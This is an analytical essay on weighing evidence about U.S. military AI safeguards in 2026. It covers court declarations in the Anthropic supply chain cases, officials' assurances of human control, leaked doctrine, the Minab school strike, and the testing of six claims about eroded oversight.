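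Sworn witnesses can also contradict each other. In a memo, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military operations. He later swore that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting, where company leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that neither she nor any colleague had ever said the company wanted such a role, AIChief reports. Both may be sincere, because an official could interpret as a veto what the company meant as an offer of flexibility. A declaration deserves most weight on what the witness personally saw or did, and Heck can't know firsthand what every colleague said.

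Both sides chose their witnesses and what to ask them. Judge Lin ruled without a trial because she found that the important facts were not in dispute. Where her order calls a fact "undisputed", the government may have agreed with it or may have offered no evidence in reply. For some claims, she could consider only the papers that officials had compiled to support the designation. That file was about excluding a vendor, so the lack of Claude test reports in it doesn't show that none exist.

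Other papers on the docket aren't sworn. The brief attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that existing law does too little to control AI surveillance. It is advocacy by two civil liberties groups, but it cites official letters that an observer could look up. The government's exhibits include a news article about a leaked Anthropic memo, and the article is no more reliable for having been filed in court.

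### Where the cases stand

The two courts have reached opposite results. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March. In August she held that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation violated the procurement statute he had cited in her case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

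On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 supply chain law or the Constitution. Citing only one of these rulings gives a misleading account of the dispute. Neither court had to rule on whether the department tests its AI well enough, so observers can use the evidence about testing without deciding which court was right.

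Summaries of the rulings need checking too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes Judge Karen Henderson as dissenting because Anthropic fell within the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That reasoning would support the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, predicted that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court changes the result, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, whatever happens to the designation that Judge Lin struck down.

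## Weighing official statements and leaks

Most public claims about military AI come from people who are not under oath. Officials speak to reporters, and insiders leak documents or talk anonymously. Critics of the Pentagon tend to trust the leaks, while its defenders tend to trust the official statements. Both are testimony, and a reader can use the same five questions to assess them.

1. Who is speaking? Reporters can go back to a named admiral in a year and ask whether a claim still holds. Readers can't even tell whether "a defense official" is the same person as last time.

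2. How does the speaker know? A spokesperson usually repeats what another office supplied. An analyst who worked on a target list knows about that list, but perhaps nothing about the lawyers' review of it.

3. What does the speaker stand to gain? Leakers have interests too, such as keeping blame away from their own office.

4. How exact are the words? "Does not", "will not" and "must not" are respectively a description, a prediction and a rule.

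5. Does anything independent agree? Ten outlets that repeat one Bloomberg story are still one witness.

### The 2019 statement on senior review

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the ..." under Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense returned to the statement in early 2023 and saw two possible meanings. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill to need the review, or some had and the Deputy Secretary waived it each time. The word "required" fits both, because a weapon with a waiver no longer has to go through the review.

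The first reading is more likely, because a program can easily fail to qualify in several ways, while a waiver requires an urgent military need and the Deputy Secretary's agreement. But the statement doesn't establish that the first reading is correct. The reporter could have distinguished between the two by asking how many waivers the department had granted.

Even if no weapon qualified, the United States already had weapons that could choose their own targets. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis missile defenses often have a mode in which the operator lets the computer pick targets and fire, and the directive exempts such defenses against sudden or massed attacks. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive also doesn't cover laboratory work and early experiments. Breaking Defense placed the most advanced programs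 of the time, including the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's unmanned ships, at that stage. The review also excluded weapons that the military classified as semi-autonomous.

The statement is also from 2019, so anyone who writes in 2026 that no American weapon has ever gone through senior review is relying on seven-year-old evidence. By January 2023 officials had stopped giving such a clear answer. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said they told her group at a briefing that they couldn't comment on specific weapons. That doesn't fully explain the change, because the 2019 answer hadn't named any weapon either. A weapon may have gone through review by then, or the department may only have become more cautious with the press. Either way, the change predates January 2025.

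### Three promises about humans

Officials offered many assurances of human control during 2026, using similar terms that mean different things. Two hypothetical cases show how much the meanings differ. In one, an officer receives 60 suggested targets in an hour and approves each after a glance. In the other, a commander releases drones that pick their own targets within a set area for a set time.

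| Phrase | What it promises | Officer approving 60 targets | Commander releasing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person selects or approves each target | Kept | Broken |
| Human judgment | People decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Doubtful | Arguably kept |
| Human responsibility | A person answers for the result | Kept | Kept |

Responsibility is the weakest of the three as a safeguard, because an officer is responsible even if nobody looked at the target. It still has some value, because an officer who expects to be blamed has a reason to check.

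The Pentagon official who misdescribed Directive 3000.09 to NOTUS in June 2026 combined two of these promises. The official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The word "critical" narrows the first promise without specifying which decisions qualify. The second promise covers who answers for a mistake but doesn't explain how anyone would prevent it.

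Lawmakers use the phrases differently too. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the defense bill would ensure "ultimate human responsibility". The Senate committee's text would bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that the text doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. A fourth term is "human on the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a definition in which a person oversees and can override a robot that selects targets and delivers force. An official who promises "human oversight" may mean only this arrangement.

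The strongest assurance came from Admiral Brad Cooper, who directed the war in Iran as head of Central Command. On March 11, 2026, he wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He made the statement under his own name, with direct authority over the operation, and it covered the timing of strikes as well as the targets. But he also had an interest in reassuring the public during a war, and "always" includes a future in which others will command and set policy.

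Cooper's assurance also leaves out what happens before the final decision. In the same message, he wrote that AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. If software prepares a target in seconds, readers need to know how long the officer then spends on it and what the officer can check. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

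Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Following the law is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The House committee's version of the defense bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, so the drafters evidently didn't think the existing guidelines were enough.

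Two other statements could be mistaken for descriptions of practice. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that military personnel must retain the final say on targeting decisions, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. This is a norm, and stating it doesn't show whether units follow it. SecurityWeek reported that Admiral Bradley, who oversees the military's special operations units, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, although people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. His forecast doesn't contradict Cooper about 2026, but it shows that senior commanders don't all expect "always" to last.

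### Counts of targets and users

Officials have also published large figures about AI. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces had struck more than 2,000 targets by March 5, less than a week into the Iran war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Cooper confirmed his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but didn't name any.

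Outlets have since used the figure of 1,000 for other quantities. NOTUS wrote that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reported in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System (Palantir's software for planning strikes), suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Targets struck, attacks assisted and targets suggested are different quantities. All three could be about 1,000, or outlets may have changed what the number referred to as they repeated it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI's part in these strikes obscure how far militaries are trading deliberation for speed.

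None of these counts measures a safeguard. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly people approved targets, because many people can review targets at once and planners can prepare a list years before a war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat a comparison in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This is good evidence of efficiency, but it doesn't show whether the 20 caught as many mistakes as the 2,000 did.

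The most dramatic growth figure is for the department's GenAI.mil platform. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June 2026 that its users had risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. That is about 43 percent of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million. The headline of Rogelberg's article gives the increase as 1,775 percent. The platform opened in December, so almost any successful launch would have produced a huge percentage. Michael's figures also don't show whether a "user" works with the tools daily or logged in once.

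To judge the safeguards, an observer would need to know how many people were trained, how many errors staff reported, and how many outputs were checked.

The department has produced more useful numbers in the past. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved a great deal since then, so these figures aren't a reliable description of Maven in 2026. But later figures could confirm or contradict an error rate that has a date and a human comparison.

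### Figures that move or disappear

Official numbers can also change after publication. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed four service members' deaths from its public casualty count for Operation Epic Fury, its name for the Iran campaign. It first blamed "site errors" but didn't restore the earlier total, according to Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation. It then began listing casualties from July 7 onward in a new database called "Overseas Operations", on the grounds that Epic Fury had officially ended, although fighting had resumed. Anyone who wants the full total now has to find both databases and add their counts.

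Harper suspects that the department wanted to avoid a law that limits how long troops can stay in combat without approval from Congress, but the change to the data is clear whatever the motive. The department could split its count of 378 AI uses in the same way it split these casualty figures. An observer who sees a sudden fall in the count should look for a new dataset that starts where the old one stops.

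### Three kinds of leak

A leaked document is most useful when readers have the full text and the department has acknowledged it, or when readers can match its details to other records. They can then check the date and signature and see what the document omits.

More often a reporter sees a document and describes it. In March 2026, Bloomberg saw a memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, meaning one with its own lasting place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg on "stable funding". Readers of such a story depend on the reporter's choice of passages, and wouldn't know if Feinberg had also attached conditions on testing that the reporter left out.

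An anonymous account without a supporting document is the weakest kind of leak. The reporter may know the source's identity and level of access, but readers usually get only a phrase such as "a person familiar with the matter", which could describe the officer who approved a strike or someone who heard about it secondhand.

Even when observers know that a document is real, they may not know whether it is a draft that nobody will sign, an order that people have to follow, or a record of what people did.

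### The revised targeting doctrine

On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised "Joint Targeting", its doctrine on how the armed forces choose and attack targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), published by the Beninese outlet La Nouvelle Tribune, summarizes the report. The department approved the new version in April but didn't publish it. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action, while the new version describes future systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision.

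Two officials replied to Bloomberg. One, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from operations. The other, from the department, said its AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. Neither seems to have disputed that the document exists, so the leak is stronger evidence than an anonymous account. The public still cannot read the document's wording.

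The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) provides some independent support for an April revision of JP 3-60, the joint publication on targeting. It lists a new edition of the Air Force's targeting doctrine, approved on May 1, 2026, that incorporates updates from JP 3-60, including 50 revised definitions, although those updates could come from an earlier revision. The targeting entry doesn't mention AI, while the entry for another publication in the same issue does. The targeting entry does mention new requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm, so not all of that spring's changes to targeting doctrine reduced protections.

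The department approved the joint document, so it isn't a draft, but it isn't quite an order either. The Air Force describes its own doctrine as authoritative guidance that commanders apply to the situation they face. The joint document is certainly not evidence of practice. The second official's assurance is about the tools in use in June 2026, and the disputed passage is about tools the military might use later, so both can be accurate.

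If Bloomberg's description is right, the written guidance has become looser about who may start a step. How much that matters depends on the step, since software that decides to point a camera at a road is very different from software that decides to match a missile to a building. Only the text could show which steps the change is meant to cover and whether it comes with conditions. The official said the work began "several years" ago, so at least part of it probably predates the current administration.

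*Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), published by Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, announces in its headline that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. The sentence it quotes from the doctrine is milder. Translated back from Russian, it reads that the speed of future combat and rivals' progress in AI *may* require the armed forces to begin using fully autonomous systems. A twice-translated sentence can't be relied on for the doctrine's exact wording, but even this version is a forecast.

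### The Autonomous Warfare Command memo

DefenseScoop obtained a one-page memo about a planned military command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote the memo, which is dated November 30. They run Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, and addressed the memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the heads of defense agencies.

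| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

Only DefenseScoop has reported the memo, and the Pentagon hadn't commented when the story appeared on December 2. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that Hegseth announced the wider plan in a speech on September 30 and discussed it in public with the service secretaries in October, so that plan is not in doubt. Exact dates and named authors also make the memo easy to test. If no nomination follows by early January, either the project has slipped or the report was wrong.

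The memo is a narrow order in which West and Strasiser directed their own project to meet a schedule. They report to Hegseth, but Vincent's story doesn't establish that they can give orders to the combatant commanders who received the memo. The memo can't be evidence of practice, because the command doesn't exist yet and even the first deadline fell two days after the story.

The memo contains almost nothing about safeguards. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and it doesn't mention testing or human judgment. This omission is weak evidence that the command will neglect them, because a one-page schedule would probably leave them out even if the command planned to follow Directive 3000.09 fully.

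The document says that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The project is seeking acquisition powers and others like those of a military service, so an observer who waits for a new law to define those powers could miss a memorandum that delegates many of them. It would be useful to find out who would decide whether the command's weapons need senior review, and who would test them.

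### What a wrongly hit target can show

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian officials reported at least 175. Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved because the military was using it widely in the campaign.

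The fullest account of the military's preliminary findings comes from The New York Times (2026), which spoke to unnamed officials and others. Officers at Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and officials thought this unlikely.

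Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a firmer conclusion from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources said a fixed site like this one would normally come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could scrutinize. People would look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they noticed something odd, they would ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether anyone had asked for that comparison at Minab.

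Other accounts are harder to fit together. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but also refers to an "AI-generated target list" that included the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said officials had identified the building as a factory, a second who mentioned an arms depot nearby, and a third who described confusion about why the building was on the list. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen because the computer systems weren't connected. CNN's sources also blamed old information, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says analysts couldn't update all of it before the strikes began.

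Some of these accounts may be compatible. AI software could have assembled the day's target list from a database entry that a person typed in before 2013. A reporter could then truthfully write either that AI generated the list or that a human made the mistake.

The ruins of a building don't show which explanation is right. The same missile could have hit the same school because an analyst never updated a file, because software misread an image and an officer approved the result, because an officer ignored a software warning, or because nobody ran the software that would have raised one. According to The New York Times, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data drawn from old maps. That error, made long before Claude or Maven existed, closely resembles the one reported at Minab.

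Officials' interests don't show whether old data was the cause either. Blaming the data protects a targeting system that the department is expanding, but it also exposes the Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command to criticism. Several newspapers agree that the data was outdated, which would be stronger evidence if readers could tell that their anonymous sources were different people. The explanation about old data is still the best supported, because satellite images that anyone can inspect show the fence and the school's separate entrances.

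If people approved the target, the strike is compatible with Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions, because a human in the loop can still approve the wrong building.

Nor can one strike show that safeguards eroded. It happened about a year after the department let much of its civilian harm program collapse, and it is reasonable to wonder whether a fuller staff would have noticed the playground. But the sequence alone doesn't show that anyone on that staff would have reviewed this target, or that reviewers in 2024 caught errors of this kind. An investigation could show it by publishing the following:

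| What investigators would publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| When analysts entered the site, what they called it, and when they last reviewed it | Whether the error was older than the software |
| Logs of each program that handled the target, with its version and output | Whether AI was involved, and in what role |
| Who checked the target, when, and what they could see | Which human check failed, or whether someone skipped it |
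| Whether anyone requested the image comparison, and the result | Whether an available AI check went unused |
| The rules for each step, and how often staff followed them in earlier campaigns | Whether practice had become weaker |

The second item may not exist. After reportedly AI-enabled strikes killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If that is accurate, the records were inadequate in 2024. Unless the military had begun keeping better logs by the time of Minab, even an investigator with every clearance might be unable to answer the question about it.

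The department hasn't published its findings on the Iran school strike. It began an independent investigation in March, and by July it had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) both reported that the findings would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections. Both outlets are partisan, and Crust News was relaying Bloomberg, so they probably count as one source. A later news search found no sign of a release.

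When the report comes out, its summary may well attribute the strike to "human error". That would not rule out a role for AI, because a person who trusts a wrong suggestion from a machine has also made a human error. Readers should look for the logs and the times of each check before deciding that AI played no part.

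## Testing six claims of erosion and continuity

Public arguments about military AI seldom concern one document at a time. A speaker claims that the rules are gone, or that a human always decides, and backs this up with whatever directives, staffing figures and quotations are at hand. Six such claims cover most of the dispute, four from the department's critics and two from its defenders. Each can receive one of four verdicts:

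- Shown: evidence of the right kind establishes the claim, and no plausible reading of that evidence leaves the claim false.
- Supported: the evidence makes the claim more likely than not, but a plausible alternative survives.
- Undetermined: the public evidence would look much the same whether the claim were true or false.
- Contradicted: evidence of the right kind establishes that the claim is false.

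A verdict applies only to the claim as restated, and only as of early December 2026. Restating a claim makes it easy to cheat, because almost any claim becomes true if it is weakened enough. A fair restatement keeps what listeners would have understood the original to mean.

### Combining sources

Two press reports of one audit are a single piece of evidence. Breaking Defense and Defense News both covered GAO's June 2026 audit of DOT&E, the weapons testing office. An August letter from lawmakers, posted by the Office of Senator Warren, cites the audit and a Military Times article about it, which is the Defense News story on a sister site. Someone who counted the audit, both articles and the letter would have four sources for one finding. A story can also be copied across several sites, and the page carrying Oliverio's story on the Responsible AI audit has circulation tags for six related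 publications.

The lawmakers' letter also cites Hegseth's May 2025 memo ordering the cuts, which counts as separate evidence. Hegseth wanted a smaller office and GAO warned about the consequences, but the memo and GAO's audit both give 30 as the number of civilian posts DOT&E was cut to. This is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because neither side had a reason to repeat the other's mistakes.

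When apparent opponents agree, they may still share an interest or a source. In June 2026 Gallego called Directive 3000.09 the "core Pentagon policy document" on autonomous weapons, and a department official also cited it to NOTUS as current policy. But Gallego was warning about a rewrite, and that warning only makes sense if there is still a rule worth keeping. Both could also have relied on the same public website.

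Evidence about one measure can't cancel evidence about another. The Department of Defense directive makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons. In February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. The duty remains in force despite the vacancies, but it doesn't show that the staffing is adequate. It is unclear who in CDAO now writes the guidance, though it may be another branch of the office.

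In the table below, a source that "establishes" something can settle it alone, while one that "suggests" something needs support from elsewhere.

| Source | Rule in force | Capacity | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text, complete and dated | Establishes | Suggests, if it creates posts or duties | Does not reach |
| Staffing table | Does not reach | Establishes, for its date | Does not reach |
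| Budget table | Does not reach | Suggests | Does not reach |
| Audit that checked records | Establishes | Establishes | Establishes, for the cases examined |
| Audit based on interviews or a survey | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests |
| Status page for a recommendation | Suggests | Suggests | Does not reach |
| Waiver notice to Congress, if released | Does not reach | Does not reach | Establishes that officials waived a senior review |
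| Sworn court declaration | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests, more strongly if the witness did the work |
| Official's statement to the press | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests |
| Leaked document | Establishes, if complete and acknowledged | Suggests | Suggests, if it records past actions |
| Anonymous account | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests |
| Mistaken strike | Does not reach | Does not reach | Suggests |

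Only two of these sources can establish anything about practice, and outsiders rarely get either. Several pieces of suggestive evidence can together justify a verdict of "supported", but only if they come from separate witnesses rather than from many articles quoting the same official.

### Claim 1: the rules on autonomous weapons have been scrapped

Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* comes close to this claim, saying that the new rules on autonomous weapons will sit in a secret annex that neither lawmakers nor ordinary citizens can examine. The article appears to have merged two separate orders in NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a summary of the memorandum, lists the update of the directive and the classified annex as separate tasks with the same 90-day deadline.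 The department must also brief the defense committees in Congress on any change to the directive.

In testable form, this claim about the rule in force is that the department has canceled Directive 3000.09 and not replaced it. The best evidence for it is that the deadline for an update passed in September without a public text. The best evidence against it is that NSPM-11 orders officials to update the directive and review it every year. The claim is contradicted, because a directive still exists whether the department missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it.

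The claim does have a basis in another document, NSPM-11, which rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 dropped that policy's "multi-layered pre-deployment review requirements" while keeping language on human accountability. The president therefore did remove a layer of review for national security AI from written policy, but that layer was never part of Directive 3000.09.

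The department never had a ban on autonomous weapons, though some critics may also have one in mind. When it issued the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also called the revision "not a major policy change." The safeguards that could be lost are the requirement that senior officials approve certain weapons, the tests, and the legal reviews.

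It is not known whether an unpublished update has already loosened those requirements. A published notice canceling the directive without replacing it would reverse the verdict on the main claim. A new version that dropped the senior review would not reverse it, but most people who make the claim would reasonably feel vindicated.

### Claim 2: nothing has changed, because the policy is still in force

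The official who spoke to NOTUS gave the department's position that the military operates "in full compliance with all U.S. laws and established Department policies." That could still be true if the department had just loosened its policies, because officials can comply with weak rules as well as strict ones.

Listeners would take it to mean that no safeguard on military AI has weakened since January 2025. That claim covers all three measures, although the reason offered for it concerns only the rule. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 is still the latest public version, which supports the claim. But the president rescinded a policy that was in force in January 2025, and DOT&E lost about half its authorized civilian posts. One counterexample is enough to disprove this claim, so the verdict is "contradicted."

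The premise that Directive 3000.09 remains in force unchanged is better supported than the conclusion. It is supported but not shown, because an unpublished update would leave the public record the same. The Senate committee's draft to write the directive's review process into law suggests that senators of both parties believed there was a process to preserve. But the Arms Control Association reports that the committee finished the draft on June 10, only five days after President Trump ordered the update.

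Even an unchanged text can protect people less as weapons change. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that Congress might write an AI policy and find it outdated six months later. Directive 3000.09 is nearly four years old. Horowitz says it was meant to adapt to new technology, and a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" can cover a drone swarm that nobody had built in 2023. The same flexibility lets officials accept less human judgment without changing the text. Someone who compared only the two texts would miss this, so the claim needs evidence about how reviewers apply the standard.

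Two documents could still support much of the defenders' position. One is the governance policy for national security AI that NSPM-11 ordered, if it restored the reviews that the rescinded policy required. The other is a staffing record showing that an office as independent as DOT&E took over the work of the lost posts.

### Claim 3: the Responsible AI office was gutted after January 2025

Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, accused Hegseth of deciding to "massively gut DOT&E" (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *Smith Statement in Response to Hegseth Gutting DOT&E*). Smith had a signed order cutting that office. No such order is publicly known for the Responsible AI Division, so the same claim about the division needs separate evidence.

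The testable claim, which concerns capacity, is that the division had far fewer people in February 2026 than in January 2025 because of decisions made in between. The best evidence for it is GAO's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny, that only three of ten posts were filled and officials expected no new hiring during the restructuring. The best evidence against it is that the office's troubles began earlier, since its council stopped meeting in late 2024 and DoD OIG found CDAO behind on its AI policy that November. The verdict is undetermined because nobody has published the division's headcount for January 2025.

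The department-wide losses give some idea of how much that missing number matters. Defense One (2026) reports that about 110,000 civilians left within roughly a year of Hegseth's taking office. That was about 14 percent of the civilian workforce, though some 30,000 hires reduced the net loss to just over 10 percent.

If the division had eight people in January 2025, about one would have left at the department's rate of departures. The chance of losing five or more would be about 1 in 500 if each person decided independently. Members of a small team often leave together, so the true chance would be higher, but a fall from eight to three would still suggest a cause specific to this office. If the division had started with only four people, losing one would be ordinary, and the critics would have mistaken a vacancy problem for a purge.

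The department may not have a reliable count of its AI staff for that month, because GAO's recommendations on identifying the AI workforce were still open in September 2025. But the division had only ten posts, so one staffing table from around January 20, 2025, would be enough to test the claim. If it showed eight or nine filled posts, it would establish that the division shrank, although the cause would still be open to dispute. If it showed three or four, it would contradict the claim.

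Critics don't need this claim to make a serious complaint. An office with three people and a department-wide job is understaffed whatever its history.

### Claim 4: independent testing of weapons has been weakened

Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons. This can mean either that the independent testers have less capacity or that weapons now receive less independent testing, and the evidence for each claim is different.

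On capacity, the evidence shows that DOT&E could oversee less testing in early 2026 than before the May 2025 order. GAO found that the staff reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted by Breaking Defense, and reported that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle. Hegseth's order and GAO's count describe the same cut, and the staffing figures come from before and after a known date. The changes did streamline some processes, and authorized civilian posts later rose from 30 to 45, but this partial recovery only reduced the loss.

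Defenders sometimes reply, with good support, that the Pentagon's testing problems are old. In December 2025 GAO criticized the department's testing policies, and a GAO official named Oakley said that such problems had "persisted through numerous administrations over the past 35 years." Oakley added that GAO "did not compare policies across administrations," as *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports, so the December audit can't support a claim of erosion. GAO's audit of DOT&E, which the defenders' reply doesn't address, can support one because the auditors compared the office before and after the order.

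The version about practice is only supported. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that DOT&E planned to cover 152 programs, down from 251 the year before. GAO's figures for the oversight list fell from 265 to 173, also a drop of more than a third. The two pairs of figures probably come from the same list at different dates, so they count as one source. POGO, a watchdog group critical of the cuts, also reports that DOT&E dropped the XM7, an Army rifle meant to succeed the M16 and M4. The older rifles' many malfunctions had helped lead to DOT&E's creation.

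The rifle is a better example than most because it is a specific weapon losing a specific check. It still doesn't show that soldiers will receive an untested rifle, because the Army can run its own trials. Some of the other removals, such as those of canceled programs, don't reduce safety. A version of DOT&E's oversight list that gave a reason for each removal could raise the verdict from "supported" to "shown". If most of the removed programs had finished testing, the verdict would fall to "undetermined".

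The practical effect on weapons that use AI is unknown. The XM7 is a rifle, and nobody has published a count of AI weapons on the oversight list before and after the cut.

### Claim 5: a human makes every decision to use lethal force

The department's official told NOTUS that its policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper gave a similar assurance about targets in the Iran war. Directive 3000.09 contradicts this as a claim about the rule in force, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets.

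It can be restated as a claim about practice: in every American strike since January 2025, a person chose or approved the specific target before a weapon attacked it. The best evidence for this is the assurance that Cooper, the officer in charge, gave under his own name. The best evidence against it is that air defenses such as Patriot have a mode in which the computer picks targets and fires. There is no public information on whether crews have used that mode since January 2025. If they have, the word "every" is wrong, although few people would object to a computer shooting down an incoming missile.

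The claim is more plausible if limited to offensive weapons, but it remains unsettled. Just Security noted in July 2026 that no reports described the US military deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that the department had never directly stated that it wasn't doing so. Neither the lack of reports nor the lack of a denial is strong evidence, because a deployment would not be likely to leak and officials have declined to discuss specific weapons since 2023. The verdict is undetermined, both for all strikes and for offensive strikes alone.

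Studying the weapons themselves is of limited help, because the hardware would look the same if a unit had changed its procedures last month. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, could keep chasing a chosen target after losing their data link. Operators piloted them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. Such an attack passes the test, since a person chose the target before the machine took over. For Anduril's Altius drones, the evidence that operators make the final decision comes from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

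Even when an attack is documented, outside observers may not be able to tell whether the weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had hunted convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

The annual report to Congress on autonomous weapons could change this verdict. If it listed an approved and deployed offensive weapon that selects its own targets, that would be strong evidence against the claim, and a record of such a weapon attacking a target it had selected would contradict the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder, because someone would have to check the logs of thousands of strikes. If the report listed no such weapons, the verdict on the narrower claim about offensive strikes would change to supported.

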